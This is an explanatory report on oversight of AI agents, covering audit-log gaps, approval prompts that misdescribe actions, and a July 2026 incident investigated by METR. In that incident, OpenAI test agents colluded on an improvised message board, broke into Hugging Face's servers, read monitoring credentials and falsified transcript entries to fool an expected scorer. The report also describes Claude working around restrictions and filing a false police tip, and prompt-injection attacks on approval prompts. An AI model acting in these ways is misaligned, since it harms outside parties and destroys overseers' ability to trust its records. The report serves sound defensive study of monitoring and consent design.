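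Korman has the stronger argument. Microsoft's rule works for flaws that stop mattering once repaired, but repairing a logging system normally protects only the entries written afterwards. Suppose a company checks in 2026 whether an employee who left the previous June had read a confidential plan. The file's absence from the Copilot records for that June proves very little, and the company can only know this if somebody tells it. In 2024, Microsoft was reasonably concerned that some customers would not want notices that required no action from them. It added a column to its security guide that lets customers filter out such notices, so a notice about the Copilot gap would hardly have burdened them.

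Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair once, using the kind of request that had caused the problem, and got a clear result. The audit record listed the files. The site also found a list of the files in a separate compliance record, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox. Comparing the two records could reveal a fault in one of them, but not a fault in any Microsoft component that supplies both. Fuller records also have a drawback in lawsuits. The law firm Redgrave, which the site cites, points out that the other side may demand a file if logs show Copilot opened it even briefly.

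### Finding an omission

A reader can't find a gap like Copilot's by studying the log, because a question that required no file would also produce an entry without a file name. Korman found this gap while checking how the audit log responded to Copilot, to test a feature his company was developing. Datadog, a monitoring company, found another gap during unrelated research on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some changes to an agent's settings produced no audit events, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

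In both cases somebody performed a known action and then looked for its entry. Overseers can deliberately do the same. They can have an agent open a harmless test file, send an email to an internal address and change a setting, then confirm that each action appears in the log with the details they would need. They should repeat the test after every update and vary the wording of the requests, because a gap may appear only with some requests. Even if every test action appears, the log may still be missing others.

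Korman notes that when Copilot opens a document, the audit log contains a Copilot event instead of the file-access event that appears when a person opens it. He considers this correct, since the user did not open the file directly. A better design would also have the file store write its own entry for each access, naming Copilot as the reader. If separate components wrote the two entries, comparing them would reveal a file name missing from one.

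OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), a guide to common failures in web security, lists correct encoding of log data and protection against tampering or deletion as separate measures. In the refund log, encoding lets the overseer see that there are two entries and that the approval is only part of a customer's message. It cannot show whether the agent paid $400, or whether the agent made a second payment that the harness failed to record. The company's bank statement can settle both points, because neither the agent nor its harness writes it.

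## Approval prompts that misdescribe the action

A bank statement shows what the refund agent paid, but only after the money has gone. An approval prompt is meant to let a person step in before the harness carries out the tool call. A false prompt can therefore do more than misreport an action, as a false log entry does, because it can lead the person to approve a call they would have refused.

Suppose the refund agent has to ask before every payment. The overseer reads "Refund $40 for a late delivery" and clicks "allow". That approval is meaningful only if the harness is actually waiting for an answer, the payment is for $40, and nobody can change the amount afterward.

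### Who writes the description

The harness receives a tool call that contains the amount, and often a sentence from the model explaining the call. If the prompt shows only the sentence, the overseer has to rely on the model's description of the payment. When the call is for $400 but the sentence gives the amount as $40, an overseer who approves it sends the customer $400. The model may have made a mistake, or it may be following instructions that a stranger planted in a customer's message. In both cases the harness has the actual amount, because it needs it to make the payment.

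Weng (2026) writes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that approval prompts in current coding agents normally show a description of the action, although some also show the exact command. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that an attacker can make these descriptions misleading.

### The Wiz report and the vendors' replies

*GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report from the cloud security company Wiz, described AI coding assistants whose approval prompts named a different file from the one they changed. Wiz had notified six vendors in February and March. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cursor and Google treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and issued fixes.

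AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes the second flaw, CVE-2026-12958, to a missing check on links that lead outside the trusted folder. Version 1.69.0 of Language Servers for AWS, the component behind the Amazon Q Developer assistant, fixes it. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* records that Cursor versions before 3.0 could let an agent write outside the project folder without approval. GitHub rated that flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10.

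Neither notice mentions a prompt that named the wrong file. A company that learned of the flaws only from these notices would know to update but would have no reason to doubt the approvals its staff had already given.

Google released its fix on 22 May and was still considering whether to issue a CVE when Wiz published. The makers of Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Google owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, so Wiz was partly assessing its parent company's conduct.

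Anthropic rejected the report in February as outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of dangers the product is designed to resist. On 7 July it told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about such links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. Wiz printed this statement, but its summary lists a later version, 2.1.42, beside Claude Code and doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the warning existed but failed to appear in Wiz's test. Wiz confirms that versions 2.1.173 and later warn the user before writing to sensitive files.

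### Whether consent to an inaccurate prompt counts

Anthropic's reply to Wiz relied on two decisions by the user. Users must confirm that they trust a folder when they start Claude Code in it, and in Wiz's scenario the user then also approves the edit. On this view, a user who vouches for a deceptive folder is responsible for what follows. The view has some merit, because a hostile folder can do harm in many ways, such as through a program the user asks the agent to run, and every vendor has to decide which harms its product will prevent.

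The opposing argument is that consent requires accurate information. When a prompt names a harmless settings file but the edit goes to a sensitive one, Wiz calls the consent "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question, but notes that most large vendors chose to fix the behaviour.

For the purposes of oversight, Wiz has the better case. Trusting a folder is a general judgement, while approving a prompt is a decision about one particular edit. If the general judgement were enough, the prompt would be unnecessary. The tool also had to find the file in order to change it, so it had better information than the user about where the edit would go. An incident reviewer who later finds the approval in a log will wrongly conclude that a person knowingly allowed the change. Keeping approvals on a separate authorization server would store the record more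 securely without correcting that error.

The practical disagreement has narrowed now that Claude Code checks where a link leads before it asks for approval, as Wiz recommends to every vendor. Wiz also advises vendors never to write to the disk before the user agrees, because a button that appears afterwards can only undo the change.

The vendors who received the 2025 finding had also considered it outside their threat models. Weng takes this as a sign that the field hasn't agreed on what an approval should guarantee, and proposes a definition.

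### What you see is what you sign

The proposal draws on an idea from digital signatures. When someone digitally signs a contract, the signature covers the stored data, but the signer sees only the screen. If the two differ, the signature is mathematically valid for a document the signer never read. Security engineers therefore require the display to match the signed data, a rule they call *what you see is what you sign*.

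A display can only meet this rule if nobody can tamper with it. A *trusted path* is a channel between a person and a trusted component that other software can neither imitate nor alter. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, have one built in. A secure chip sends the payment details straight to the device's own screen, so malicious software on the owner's computer can't change what the owner reads.

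European payment law applies the same idea to ordinary customers. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain that the code a customer enters for a remote payment must belong to one amount and one payee. The customer has to see both, and changing either makes the code invalid, so an approval of $40 can't authorise $400. They derive a similar test for agents, in which an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs.

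Weng identifies two reasons why trustworthy approval prompts are harder to build for agents than for wallets. The suspect component of an agent writes the description itself, whereas a wallet's screen is drawn by a component separate from the suspect software. A wallet's payee and amount are also easy to read once decoded, but an agent's action may reach the operating system as a request to start a program or open a network connection. Something other than the agent has to translate that request into terms a person can judge, because the agent can't be trusted to do it.

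### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng calls the missing guarantee *Consent Integrity*. It depends on a mediator, a trusted program that sits outside the agent and intercepts each action before it takes effect. A system has Consent Integrity if every consequential action meets four conditions:

- **Truthful rendering.** The mediator works out what to show the person from the action itself. The agent's own description may appear, but only with a label that marks it as untrusted.
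- **Faithfulness.** The display includes the facts that matter for security, even if the action is written in a form that obscures them. Weng's list covers sending data over the network and to whom, running code fetched from the network, reading passwords and other credentials, destroying data irreversibly, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the trusted workspace.
- **Trusted path.** The person sees the display and answers it over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
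- **Binding to execution.** No other action can run under the approval.

A system can meet some of these conditions and still fail the overseer. A refund prompt that takes "$400" from the tool call is truthful, but it offers no protection if the agent can press "allow". A truthful prompt with a trusted path also fails if the agent can raise the amount after the click. The Claude Code fault that let a link change after the permission check was a failure of binding, and the check itself may have been accurate when it ran.

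Faithfulness is the condition that no real system can fully meet, because no analysis can predict what every program will do. The standard example is a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions instead of readable source code. Weng therefore defines a weaker version that depends on the quality of the mediator's *analyzer*, the part that interprets actions. The mediator must show every relevant fact that the analyzer can reliably extract. If the analyzer can't classify an action, the mediator must mark it *uninspectable* or high-risk.

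The aim is to prevent silent bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs after approval and the mediator neither displayed the danger nor flagged the action. If it succeeds, a poor analyzer produces many unhelpful warnings but never a false assurance. Unhelpful warnings are better for overseers than false assurances, because overseers can investigate or refuse an action marked uninspectable but have no reason to question one that looks safe.

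### What the prototype builds and what it assumes

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python, including the analyzer, the display code, and the check that binds an approval to an action. The analyzer strips out padding and decodes common encodings. If a command would run a script, the analyzer also reads the script, since the script's name doesn't show what it contains. It also tracks where files came from, so a file downloaded earlier in the session still counts as downloaded when the agent tries to run it.

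To bind the approval to the action, the prototype computes a *hash* of the approved action, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes. It compares this with the hash of the action about to run and refuses to run it if the two differ. It refused all three substitutions that Weng tried. Weng fairly describes this three-case test as a demonstration that the check works as designed.

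The prototype has no trusted path and doesn't intercept actions on a live computer. Weng specifies both features but assumes that someone else will supply them. In a finished product, the operating system would have to confine the agent so that every file change, network connection and command went through the mediator. If one route bypassed it, the agent could take harmful actions without triggering a prompt, even if every prompt the overseer did see was accurate. Weng also tested the prototype against a simple stand-in for a hostile agent, not against any commercial product. The results therefore measure how well the analyzer interprets commands, not how well a complete system would protect anyone.

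### Two tests and one trust list

The prototype fully explained 17 of the 22 malicious cases that Weng assembled and flagged the other five. It raised no false alarms on ten harmless workflows. Weng warns against relying on these figures because the same person wrote the cases and the analyzer. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own cases while missing common misuses of ordinary tools.

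For an independent test, Weng derived 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 and marked another 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 133, or 10.0%, passed without a warning.

The prototype could not explain about two-thirds of the commands it caught. For those, the overseer would have seen a warning with little indication of what was wrong. The 133 commands it missed were not all equally serious. Most wrote files to places that the analyzer regards as harmless, and eight did something as minor as creating an empty folder or file.

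Weng then measured how often the prototype would interrupt legitimate work, using tldr-pages, a community collection of everyday command-line examples. Of its 28,798 commands, the prototype prompted for 95.9% and marked 87.0% as uninspectable. Some prompts were justified, since deleting files is risky even when routine, so Weng treats the 87.0% as the better measure of needless interruption.

A single *trust list* accounts for most of both results. It names the tools whose actions can proceed without a prompt if the analyzer finds nothing dangerous in them. All 133 silent passes involved a tool on the list. In the test of everyday commands, 83.4% were uninspectable only because their tool was not on it.

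Suppose Weng added a program that compresses files to the list. Overseers would no longer see a prompt each time an agent compressed a folder, but they would also see none if an agent misused the program in a way the analyzer didn't recognise. Without a list, nothing would pass silently, and nearly everything would cause a prompt.

Better analysis can improve the trade-off. When Weng extended the analyzer to detect more kinds of file writes and more attempts to read credentials, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng argues that a mediator that only examines actions from outside can't eliminate the trade-off. Doing so would probably require following what programs do while they run.

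The 87.0% figure is probably worse than what an overseer would see in practice, because the collection covers 6,503 tools and most developers repeatedly use a small fraction of them. A company could remove many of the prompts by adding those few tools to its trust list. It would then have to examine how each one could be misused, because its agents would run these tools most often.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how well accurate prompts work when the approver pays attention. Their gateway, a program on a separate computer, builds the prompt from the tool call and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. They simulated an approver that compares each prompt with the original task. Attacks that relied on a false description succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the prompt and 3% when the gateway did. With 15 language models as approvers, the gateway's prompts raised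 the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

Sending the prompt to a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer, although a separate device should matter more if an attacker controls that computer. The results show that an accurate prompt gives an attentive reader enough information to judge the action. The experiments had no human participants, so they did not measure how attentive people are.

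### How often people say yes

Claude Code users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that it was 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when they think about the question. *Approval fatigue* is the usual name for losing attention after answering too many prompts.

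Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a specially built environment. At one point in each session, the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The dangerous commands never ran, and the testers had no projects at stake, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the prompts accurately showed a plainly dangerous command, so Consent Integrity would not have helped the 86.4% of testers who didn't refuse it.

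Many actions never reach a prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 43% of active command-line users have written rules that effectively let almost any command through. The Decoder's article on an earlier Anthropic study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reports that new users automatically approve everything in about a fifth of their sessions and that experienced users do so more often.

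Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Almost a third (31.8%) said they check which file the request names, which is sensible but fails when the prompt names the wrong file.

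Developers who review code carefully don't seem to review agent actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review, at 70% against 43%. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they had heard about and how many prompts they answered.

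Long-term data from code review support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved 30.1% of agent-submitted code changes in their early decisions and 36.8% in their late ones. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. Reviewing a code change takes longer than answering a prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts.

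In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had people supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some answered a prompt for each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some first wrote standing rules, which could have spared them repeated prompts. Salerno and colleagues, who summarise the results for 113 participants, report that the people with standing rules blocked the least overreach. These participants had chosen "ask me" for most of their rules, so they still received prompts, and they approved most of the overreaching actions themselves.

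### Accurate prompts that people misunderstand

Consent Integrity guarantees only that the prompt is true, and Weng explicitly leaves comprehension out of it. A person can read a true prompt attentively and still approve an action they would have refused if they had understood it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Some of these commands were long and complicated, while others were short and looked routine but ran a script whose contents the prompt didn't show.

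An approval prompt can describe an action accurately without showing that it breaks an earlier instruction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying individual invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The file name is correct, the auditor is an approved recipient and the prompt describes exactly what will happen. To notice the violation, the overseer would have to remember the original restriction and know how the agent made the file.

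Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to act as overseers. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of approval prompt to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but combined the relevant steps into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor.

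| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

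Exact details helped, but people who had them still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Adding the instructions and the log reduced the errors further but made the median decision about two-thirds longer. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The study had 20 unpaid volunteers per group, and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance, so the result can't settle whether stating the consequence helps.

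The volunteers also had an easier job than most overseers. They judged only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. An interface that takes half a minute to read might work well for 12 decisions but badly for 200.

A prompt's description of consequences must also come from a trustworthy source. Hossain and colleagues generate this description from a separate monitor, which records each tool call and tracks which files were used to produce others, without relying on the agent's account. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the violations it missed, an overseer would have seen a clear, well-organised prompt that omitted the crucial fact.

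### Fewer prompts

If people stop reading approval prompts after the first 50, improving the later ones will not help much. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, leaves most decisions to a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. It blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that it can, in Anthropic's words, "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". This is similar to Weng's truthful rendering, except that the reader is a model.

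The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Nobody has established which decisions should remain with a person, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the threshold for asking as an open question. The evidence on fatigue favours reserving prompts for actions that are hard to reverse and limiting how often an agent can ask. A limit is not enough by itself. Kodathala and colleagues built one into their gateway, and repeated requests still wore down a simulated human approver in roughly half the trials.

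The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention to them, so systems could also ask for approval at the planning stage, before the work starts, when one decision covers many actions. But the agent writes the plan, so approving it has the same weakness as approving a refund from the model's own summary. A person or a program outside the agent still has to compare each tool call with the approved plan.

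## The July 2026 OpenAI incident, in which agents falsified parts of their transcripts

Overseers can check an agent's tool calls against an approved plan only if the transcript records those calls correctly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing falsified some of their records, and outside investigators then had to use those records to work out what the agents had done.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

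Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

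### The false entries and the motive

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of about 1,300 transcripts.

The agents falsified parts of their transcripts because they were mistaken about how they would be graded. They had found a way to get correct answers without solving the tasks. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

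At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because looser criteria gave a figure of around half. The agents' reasoning about tampering was always about the scorer, not people. In the clearest attempts to mislead people, agents gave innocent-sounding descriptions to harmful material they submitted to Hugging Face. The agents' focus on the scorer is evidence of what they were trying to do, but it doesn't make the transcripts any safer to rely on, because a false entry meant for a scorer also misleads an investigator who reads it later.

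METR found no sign that agents had tampered with their chain of thought, the text in which a model works out what to do next. METR isn't sure why, but it raises the possibility that the agents didn't expect a scorer to read this text, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it. Investigators could therefore often read an agent's plan to falsify an entry in the same transcript as the entry itself, though overseers can't count on having that evidence in future incidents.

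### Who chose the transcripts

The investigators, two from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood, could not search OpenAI's systems, so they asked OpenAI for data and it supplied it. On the first two of their three visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To test this selection, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the selection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

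The investigators had already proposed a broader set of transcripts on 3 August. OpenAI at first preferred to continue with the existing data because assembling the rest would take much longer. In mid-August it invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI selected the transcripts with a simple text search for the message board's location, which left little room for judgement about which agents mattered.

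The investigators found the false entries only on this third visit, after an automated search for deception had missed them. If the work had ended after the second visit, METR would probably have published its findings without knowing that agents had falsified some of the evidence.

### What was still missing

METR repeated the message test on the larger set. It found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the likely author of six more. But many transcripts had gaps. Some ended too early, and one agent apparently posted a message two hours after its transcript stopped. Others lost a stretch of work when the agent's computing environment restarted. One agent found messages it had sent but didn't remember sending.

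METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The estimate is based on the messages that survived, so it excludes agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR considers it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

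The investigation also covered only events up to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked about. Agents broke further into OpenAI's systems after that date, and METR had no transcripts from those break-ins. METR therefore can't rule out that agents used their new access to change older records.

### Reconstructed times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said recovering the times of individual actions was not feasible with the time and computing power available.

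The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a website's reply. They estimated the times of the steps between two such moments by assuming the steps were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

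These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the trials came mostly from stretches where known times were close together. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The clock readings also came from the transcripts, so a false entry could in principle have made the estimates wrong. This makes a much smaller test valuable, in which OpenAI retrieved the correct times for 20 actions and METR's estimates agreed with them to within a few minutes.

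The order of events is therefore fairly reliable over hours or days, but not for two actions a minute apart. METR dismissed one apparent falsification that seemed to predate the message board, partly because the date was probably wrong.

### AI agents as readers

Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

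The analysis agents made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted harmful code under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

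The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches, including the final search for sophisticated attempts to evade security monitoring. They also couldn't question the research model or rerun it to test their explanations, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

### What OpenAI could remove

Under the agreement, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published text. METR states at the start that every cut important to its conclusions is marked in the text. The marked cuts include details of how the research model was trained and how often the agents' environments restarted.

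OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others, so readers can't check its interpretation of those against the agents' own words.

METR took no payment, although it used free access to OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000. It acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make the report more credible, but readers still depend on METR's judgement that the missing material was unimportant.

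### How much confidence the findings deserve

The attack is beyond reasonable doubt, since the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own evidence all show it. It is nearly as certain that agents falsified some entries, because the examples METR found were obvious tests.

The 7% figure is best read as a minimum. It comes from 96 transcripts that an automated search identified, and METR knows that the search missed other cases, including the agent that had started the message board.

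Claims about why agents joined the attack are less certain. An analysis agent classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and reported that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications in detail. The evidence is strong enough to say that most had this motive, but the exact number deserves little weight.

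The weakest finding is that no agent falsified its transcript extensively, because a successful falsification might leave no trace. METR replies that the tests it saw were far cruder than such a deception, and that if agents had been progressing towards one, some half-successful attempts should have turned up. This is a good argument, but it depends on unreliable AI readers spotting those attempts, and they had already overlooked cruder ones.

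### Whether graders or monitors saw false entries

OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August, the same day as METR's, gives a different impression. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR writes that agents managed to "alter outputs in our actual transcripts", which OpenAI had supplied. Critics say METR's evidence proves OpenAI's statement false.

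OpenAI is probably right that the false transcripts did not mislead graders, because, according to METR, nothing in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym read the transcripts to check how an agent had reached its answer.

The claim about monitors is harder to assess. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, and its current system was not running on these evaluations. There may have been no monitor to mislead at the time, but OpenAI's researchers later ran monitors over the transcripts to look for severe deception. If those monitors were given the same files that METR received, their input included false entries.

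OpenAI does not say whether its monitors use a different log. METR guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have used "the real transcript", like the one the investigators had. If so, a separate, unaffected copy is less likely to exist.

The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed the main log after it was written. METR found that agents had edited some logs within their reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. Greenblatt reports that the investigators did not see agents "successfully edit the source of truth" between 7 and 13 July. On this reading, as far as anyone can tell, no agent altered the transcripts after they were recorded, but some entries were already inaccurate when they were written.

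Few readers would guess from OpenAI's sentence that some entries were false. OpenAI had time to explain the difference, because on 19 August METR had sent it a draft containing the new findings. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope, so only OpenAI could have compared the two accounts before publication.

The critics go slightly too far in calling the statement proven false, since the public evidence doesn't show which logs the monitors read. But the statement gives overseers no evidence that the transcripts were accurate.

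### Records the agents did not write

None of the agents reported the attack to a person. METR searched its transcripts for attempts to do so and found between three and six agents that considered reporting it. OpenAI learned what had happened from security alerts and from evidence that Hugging Face had collected, and it had seen several warnings before then.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
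|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission | Reports no action at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | Let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After the package store failed, staff found an unauthorised administrator account | Rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
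| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | Asked the next day whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials in files the agents had stored matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

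Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the early signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

The June warning is the most instructive. A network alert shows that one machine is probing others, but not why. Staff investigated and found that ExploitGym agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The record was accurate and people understood it, but they judged that the evaluation could continue.

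When the package store broke down a week later, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although others did. They repaired the known weaknesses and allowed testing to resume. Agents had built a new board by 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and at first seemed unconnected to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had kept in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

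Hugging Face's records also support part of METR's account. The company reports that it shut the attackers out on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access on the same day. This match is better evidence than agreement between two transcripts, because the agents did not write Hugging Face's report.

Outsiders can examine some of Hugging Face's evidence. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's report of 29 July includes code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost entirely text, with a timeline at the end. Outsiders therefore largely have to trust OpenAI's account of when its alerts occurred and what they contained. The alerts may be independent of the agents, but OpenAI has an interest in how its response appears when it describes them.

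A security tool is independent only while agents can't control it. On 19 July, after the first alert and before OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. If they had, its later alerts might have been no more reliable than the transcripts. Signed and chained logs could help reveal changes to past alerts, but they could not stop an agent from switching off a sensor.

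OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning and tool use to evaluations of its most advanced models. It says the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But staff had received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and earlier detection would not have changed their decision.

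A new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under the June approach, the evaluation continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

### Accurate records that nobody read in time

An agent's actions can go unnoticed even when it falsifies nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

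In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Stronger protection against false entries would not have shortened that delay, because a person or program still had to notice that the agent had sent information to an outside organisation. A harness could flag every tool call that submits a form or sends a message to an outside website, and show those calls to a person first. This would miss other kinds of harmful action, but reviewers would have far fewer records to read promptly.

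Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution while people read records more slowly than agents produce them. An agent that can't reach the internet can't send a false tip to the police, even if nobody reads its transcript for two months. But OpenAI's agents were also supposed to have no internet access, so somebody has to check that the block works.

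## What tamper-evident logs can prove

A tamper-evident log could have helped METR determine whether OpenAI's agents had changed older records, but it would not have helped with the false entries METR found, which were apparently wrong when the harness wrote them. The basic methods for making such logs date from the 1990s, and the logging systems researchers proposed for agents in 2026 mostly recombine them.

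### Hash chains

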